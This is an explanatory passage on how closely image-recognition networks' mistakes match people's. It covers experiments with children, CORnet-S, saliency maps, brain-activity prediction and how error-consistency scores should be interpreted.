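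The extra time also matters for claims that networks are more accurate than people. But the 200-millisecond limit in the 2021 benchmark can't fully explain the networks' lead, since the best networks were also more accurate than people on LAION-C, where people had 2.5 seconds.

The effect of viewing time on the consistency gap is less clear. Ollikka and colleagues reported error consistency only for the shortest time, and with unlimited time people made almost no mistakes to compare. For line drawings, the average kappa between two people was almost the same in Alvarez and Konkle's 50-millisecond online test as in the laboratory test, which showed the images for longer. This suggests that agreement between people on line drawings doesn't depend strongly on viewing time, although the two tests also differed in other ways.

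### Children

Adults may share mistakes because they have had decades to learn how fog, dirt and bad lighting affect the way objects look. If so, young children should make different mistakes. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2022) tested this with nine adults and 146 children and adolescents aged 4 to 15.

The experiment used the same 16 categories as the benchmark experiment and also showed a mask after each image, but the researchers adapted it for young children. Each image stayed on the screen for 300 milliseconds, and the children answered without a time limit by pointing to a picture on a sheet of paper. They played the role of a spy, detective, scientist or safari guide in training, and could stop after any block of 20 images.

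Each child took part in one of three experiments, with salt-and-pepper noise, eidolon scrambling or cue-conflict images. The researchers compared them with five networks trained on very different amounts of data:

- VGG-19 and a ResNeXt, with 1.3 million images each;
- BiT-M, with 14 million;
- SWSL, with 940 million;
- SWAG, with 3.6 billion.

On images with noise, error consistency averaged 0.361 between people from different age groups (4- to 6-year-olds, 7- to 9-year-olds and adults) and 0.127 between people and networks. Young children failed on many of the same noisy images as adults, and the eidolon experiment produced a similar pattern. Children also resembled adults on cue-conflict images, where even the youngest group had a shape bias of 88%, compared with up to 97% in the other age groups.

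The average of 0.127 probably makes modern networks look worse than they are, because it includes VGG-19 and the ResNeXt, which were much less accurate than people on distorted images. Without separate averages, we can't tell whether networks with more training data came closer to people. The five networks also agreed poorly with each other, averaging at most 0.18 at any level of noise. ImageNet-trained CNNs agreed strongly in earlier studies, and the large differences in training data and accuracy among these five networks may explain the lower agreement here.

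The individual comparisons are noisy too. Some children stopped early, and Huber and colleagues accepted any pair of observers with at least 20 images in common. For two observers who are both 75% accurate and have a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval for kappa with 20 images would be roughly 0.9 wide. Averaging over many children reduces this noise, but each experiment had only three adults.

Children were less accurate than adults overall, but much of the gap came from particular categories. The youngest group recognised only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on cars and airplanes. Relative to their accuracy on clean images, they coped with noise about as well as adults. This fits the idea that children learn more categories as they grow up without changing how they recognise objects.

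Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images a child has seen. As an upper limit, they counted every fixation, the short pause between eye movements, as a new image. At around three fixations per second, this adds up to about 779 million images by the age of 13 to 15. SWAG almost exactly matched this age group's accuracy on the more strongly distorted images, but it had processed 7.2 billion images in training, counting repetitions. The true difference in the number of images is probably larger, because successive fixations often show nearly the same scene.

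The comparison leaves out what evolution may have built into the visual system and what children learn from touch and movement. Even so, it makes it unlikely that people cope with distortions simply because they have seen more images than networks have. Networks can match people's accuracy by training on much more data, but the low error consistency suggests that they still make different mistakes.

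### Ordinary photographs

Undistorted images provide the weakest evidence, although they would be the most natural test of whether the mismatch matters outside the laboratory. In the noise experiment, Huber and colleagues found only chance-level consistency between people and networks on greyscale photographs without noise. People of different ages still agreed with each other more than chance predicts, though less than on noisy images.

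This could mean that networks fail on different ordinary photographs than people do, although the test left out many of the ambiguous pictures on which both might have failed. To avoid discouraging the children, the researchers had used only photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments. The adults' remaining mistakes are more likely to be slips, while the children's partly reflect categories they didn't know, such as clocks. Shared gaps in knowledge could raise the agreement between children even if they process images differently.

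There were even fewer errors to compare on the upright objects in the unusual-poses experiment. Four of the five vision networks made no mistakes, and the fifth made one in 51 images. People made a few, which the researchers attribute mostly to wrong key presses and misunderstood labels.

Xu and colleagues found that for some distortions, error consistency between people and models rose slightly as the images became moderately difficult, even though accuracy fell. They don't know why. The distortion may cause both people and models to misclassify borderline images, adding shared mistakes to the few that people make on clear images. If so, low error consistency on ordinary photographs could partly reflect a lack of informative mistakes rather than a larger difference between people and models.

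## What do shared mistakes reveal about how a network recognises objects?

Shared mistakes are weak evidence that a network recognises objects the way people do, because some images may be hard for any observer. Unrelated mistakes are better evidence that the two use different strategies, as long as both are about equally accurate and the person's answers aren't mostly guesses. Researchers have also compared which parts of an image people and networks rely on, and how well networks predict brain activity. Both comparisons reveal large differences, but a network that does well on one measure often does badly on another.

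### When different mistakes imply different strategies

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann argue that making similar mistakes is necessary for sharing a strategy, but not sufficient. Two observers who follow the same procedure should fail on the same images, so a kappa of 0 would mean that their strategies differ. A high kappa would not prove that they share a strategy, because different procedures can give the same answers, as the sorting algorithms Quicksort and Mergesort do.

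The philosopher Hans Reichenbach argued that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause. By this principle, mistakes shared by networks and people need a common cause, but it may lie in the images rather than in how they recognise objects. If fog hides an object completely, for example, every observer fails on that picture.

The claim that a kappa of 0 rules out a shared strategy has two exceptions. One is random noise inside the observers. Suppose two people use exactly the same strategy, and each has the same chance *p* of naming a given image correctly. If their slips are independent, their expected kappa over many images is

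kappa = variance of *p* across images / (*m* × (1 − *m*))

where *m* is the average of *p*. Say they have a 95% chance on 80 easy images and a 20% chance on 20 hard ones. The average is 80%, the variance is 0.09, and kappa is 0.09 / 0.16, or 0.56. If they instead had an 80% chance on every image, the variance and kappa would both be 0, even though they still shared a strategy.

But noise probably doesn't explain the gap between people and networks. A standard network gives the same answer every time it sees an image. People agree with each other well beyond chance, so their answers contain a stable pattern that a network with the same strategy should reproduce. In the example, a noise-free network that got the 80 easy images right and the 20 hard ones wrong would have a kappa of 0.75 with each person, higher than the kappa between the two people.

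Unequal accuracy is the more serious exception. Two people might use the same strategy, but one has lost her glasses and gets only 20% of the images right, while the other gets 95%. Even if the second person is right on every image the first gets right, their kappa is only about 0.03. A low kappa is good evidence of different strategies only if the two accuracies allow a much higher one.

### CORnet-S

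CORnet-S, the recurrent network modelled on the primate visual system, shows how these exceptions matter. Its developers called it the "current best model of the primate ventral visual stream", the chain of brain areas that recognises objects. It had the best Brain-Score result at the time and captured differences in how long monkeys need to recognise each image.

On cue-conflict images, however, CORnet-S made mistakes very similar to those of ResNet-50, which is purely feedforward. The two networks had a kappa of 0.711, while CORnet-S averaged 0.066 with people. Its highest kappa with any person was lower than the lowest kappa between two people. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann concluded that CORnet-S probably uses a very different strategy from the human brain, and that recurrence doesn't necessarily change a network's behaviour.

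The two networks each named the shape on about 18% of the 1,280 images, or 230. Their kappa of 0.711 means that about 176 of these images were the same for both networks. If their successes were unrelated, they would share only about 41.

The kappa of 0.066 is harder to interpret because people named the shape about 78% of the time, and with accuracies this different, kappa can't exceed about 0.12. Of the 230 images that CORnet-S got right, a typical person also got about 207 right, compared with about 179 expected by chance. The necessary condition, taken literally, therefore doesn't rule out a shared strategy here.

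The evidence that CORnet-S differs from people is stronger. It preferred texture to shape about as strongly as ResNet-50 did, and its accuracy on distorted images also followed ResNet-50's. The error consistency of 0.711 between the two networks shows that a network with a more brain-like design and a high Brain-Score can still fail on largely the same images as an ordinary CNN. It doesn't prove that they work in the same way, because shared mistakes aren't sufficient evidence of that between two networks either.

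### Why networks agree with each other

On cue-conflict images, line drawings and silhouettes, the sixteen CNNs from 2020 agreed with each other more than people did. Networks from the same family agreed most on average, but the most similar pair, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, came from different families. Their kappa was 0.793, although they have 18 and 121 layers respectively and their layers are connected differently.

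Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues attribute this agreement to shortcuts that networks learn from the same training photographs. Both of their predictions held on the five image sets they checked. The explanation also fits the finding that tiny changes to an image designed to fool one network often fool others.

The evidence isn't conclusive. Some of the predicted differences were small, and the researchers acknowledge that their hypothesis may be wrong. Qian and colleagues found that the way researchers convert 1,000 classes into 16 categories may also have inflated the agreement on line drawings. Even if the networks share shortcuts, their kappa doesn't show which ones.

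This agreement makes one network a poor check on another. Two networks that are each 80% accurate would both be wrong on 4% of images if their mistakes were unrelated, but on about 15% if their kappa were 0.7.

### Which parts of an image people and networks use

Researchers can study what networks rely on by mapping which parts of an image matter most to a network and comparing these maps with people's. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) did this for 84 networks in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. Most of their human data came from ClickMe, an online game in which players mark the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and a CNN predicts the object from them. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player marks it.

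For each network, the researchers mapped how strongly a small change to each pixel would affect the output. They correlated this map with the human one and divided the result by 0.66, the correlation between the maps from two halves of the players. The highest score any network reached was 38%, from a correlation of 0.25.

That network was DenseNet-121. Among networks with higher ImageNet accuracy, the maps became less like people's. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8%, scored 22%, the same as a BagNet with 63% accuracy. People mostly marked parts of the object, such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

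These maps are a fairly crude measure. Players tend to mark the middle of the picture, and the average of all the human maps matched individual human maps better than about half of the networks did. The human maps also record what people believe is important, which may differ from what their visual system uses.

The researchers therefore tested directly how people use the marked regions. They gave 199 online participants about half a second to decide whether a picture contained an animal, and varied how much of the important region was visible, from 1% to 100%. They then compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more of the region became visible. Again, the more accurate networks were less like people. But the network most like people was the BagNet, which can't represent an object's overall shape. Evidently, a network can match people on this test while recognising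 objects in a way most people would consider quite unlike their own.

Fel and colleagues also trained four networks to produce more human-like maps. They penalised each network for differences between its map and people's, measured at several levels of coarseness, as well as for wrong labels. A vision transformer's score rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy by 4%. Its decisions about animals also became more like people's, although the training hadn't targeted those decisions.

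This is good evidence that the transformer's design didn't prevent it from using the same regions as people. The experiments didn't measure error consistency on distorted images, so they don't show whether using those regions also makes a network fail on the same images as people.

### Predicting brain activity

Neuroscientists compare networks with brains by recording neurons while a monkey looks at images. They fit a weighted combination of a network's internal responses to match each neuron's activity, then test how well that combination predicts the neuron's response to new images. In early studies, networks that were better at naming objects also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing.

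Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that this was no longer true. Across 135 networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy predicted the activity less well. Six networks trained on the ClickMe maps predicted it better than any of the others. The recordings came from only two monkeys, who saw 14 images each, and from regions that respond strongly to faces. However, the researchers found the same decline in three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score.

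Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that more accurate networks predicted brain activity better up to about 70% ImageNet accuracy, and worse beyond that. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people on ImageNet, predicted it no better than a small network from 2019. Size, design and training data did not explain why some of the more accurate networks predicted the activity better than others.

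The same paper reports that networks' errors became more like people's as accuracy improved. If all these results are right, some networks came to make mistakes more like people's while using features less like those people use, so shared mistakes would be unreliable evidence of shared features.

In contrast to findings of a decline in the match with brains, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that better-performing language and vision models match brain activity more closely, across very different designs and training methods. The direction of the trend may therefore depend on the recordings, the models or how researchers compare them.

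Networks that better match brain activity don't reliably make more human-like mistakes either. Parthasarathy and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet, including the one whose first two layers were trained separately. The table shows how much of the variation in the activity of V2, an early visual area in monkeys, each version explained.

| Version of AlexNet | V2 activity explained | Error consistency with people | ImageNet accuracy |
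|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 0.165 | 59% |
| Adversarial training | 40% | 0.176 | 40% |
| First two layers trained separately | 42% | 0.211 | 53% |

Adversarial training produced most of the improvement in predicting V2 but less than a quarter of the improvement in error consistency. Both altered versions made more human-like mistakes than the standard one, although they were less accurate on ImageNet.

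### Whether the measures agree

These measures often rank networks differently, which suggests that they don't all capture a single quality of being human-like. In *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) analysed the scores of 80 networks on 69 measures and found that the average correlation between two measures was only 0.198. Measures that used the same human answers agreed strongly, but behavioural and neural measures often agreed poorly, and some of their correlations were negative.

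The similarity between a network's maps and people's did not correlate significantly with any other measure. They may still be related, because the comparison included only 42 networks and used a very strict test, so even a correlation of 0.4 wouldn't have counted as significant. Noise in the measures could also have lowered the correlations.

Combining the measures into one score can hide these disagreements. Brain-Score averages a network's neural and behavioural scores, but the behavioural scores vary more, so they dominate the ranking. The two highest-ranked networks came only 71st and 75th on the neural measures. Ahlert and colleagues suggest treating similarity to human perception as multidimensional.

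Shape bias also has a weakness. It excludes answers that name neither the shape nor the texture, so a network can score highly while classifying badly. Reporting all the answers would avoid this problem. The standard ResNet-50 named the shape on 18% of cue-conflict images and had a shape bias of 21%, so it must have named the texture on about 66% and something else on about 16%. It therefore recognised the textures well, which its shape bias alone doesn't show.

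### Whether benchmarks can test explanations

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022) that predicting human errors or brain activity on a benchmark doesn't test any hypothesis about which features produce the match. A network might use features that merely tend to occur with the ones people use. They prefer experiments that change one property of an image at a time, and argue that deep networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments in psychology.

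Two replies from 2023 defended the use of networks as models. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the whole approach. James DiCarlo and colleagues criticised Bowers and colleagues for offering no alternative models, defended shared benchmarks, and described plans to add new comparisons with people to Brain-Score.

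The objection holds for a single error consistency score. CLIP's score of 0.28 doesn't show which features the model shares with people, and two networks' scores can differ partly because their accuracies differ.

Researchers can still use the same score in a controlled experiment. Wolff and colleagues blurred the images, changing only the detail that reached the network, and its mistakes became more like people's. They also predicted roughly the right amount of blur from separate measurements of human vision. This experiment tests a specific hypothesis about fine detail, which a ranking of unrelated networks can't do.

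### What a user can predict

Someone who uses a network may care more about when it will fail than about how it works. Error consistency measures how well a person's success or failure on an image predicts the network's. If both have accuracy *p*, the network's chance of being right is *p* + kappa × (1 − *p*) on images the person gets right, and *p* × (1 − kappa) on images the person gets wrong.

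The table assumes that both are 72% accurate, which is close to the human average on the benchmark.

| Kappa with the person | Chance of being right when the person is right | Chance of being right when the person is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated mistakes) | 72% | 72% |
| 0.28 (CLIP's average) | 80% | 52% |
| 0.37 (OpenCLIP with blurred images) | 82% | 45% |
| 0.43 (average for another person) | 84% | 41% |

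With CLIP's average kappa, the network would still fail on a fifth of the images that the person names correctly. It is therefore only slightly more likely to be right on an image that looks easy to the person than on an average image. Another person would fail on 16% of the images that the first names correctly, so replacing the network with a person would leave much of the uncertainty.

These figures apply only to images like those in the test. For instance, a network might misread the same scans as a radiologist for months while relying partly on a metal token that identifies the hospital. Its agreement with the radiologist would not show how well it would read scans from a hospital with a different token.
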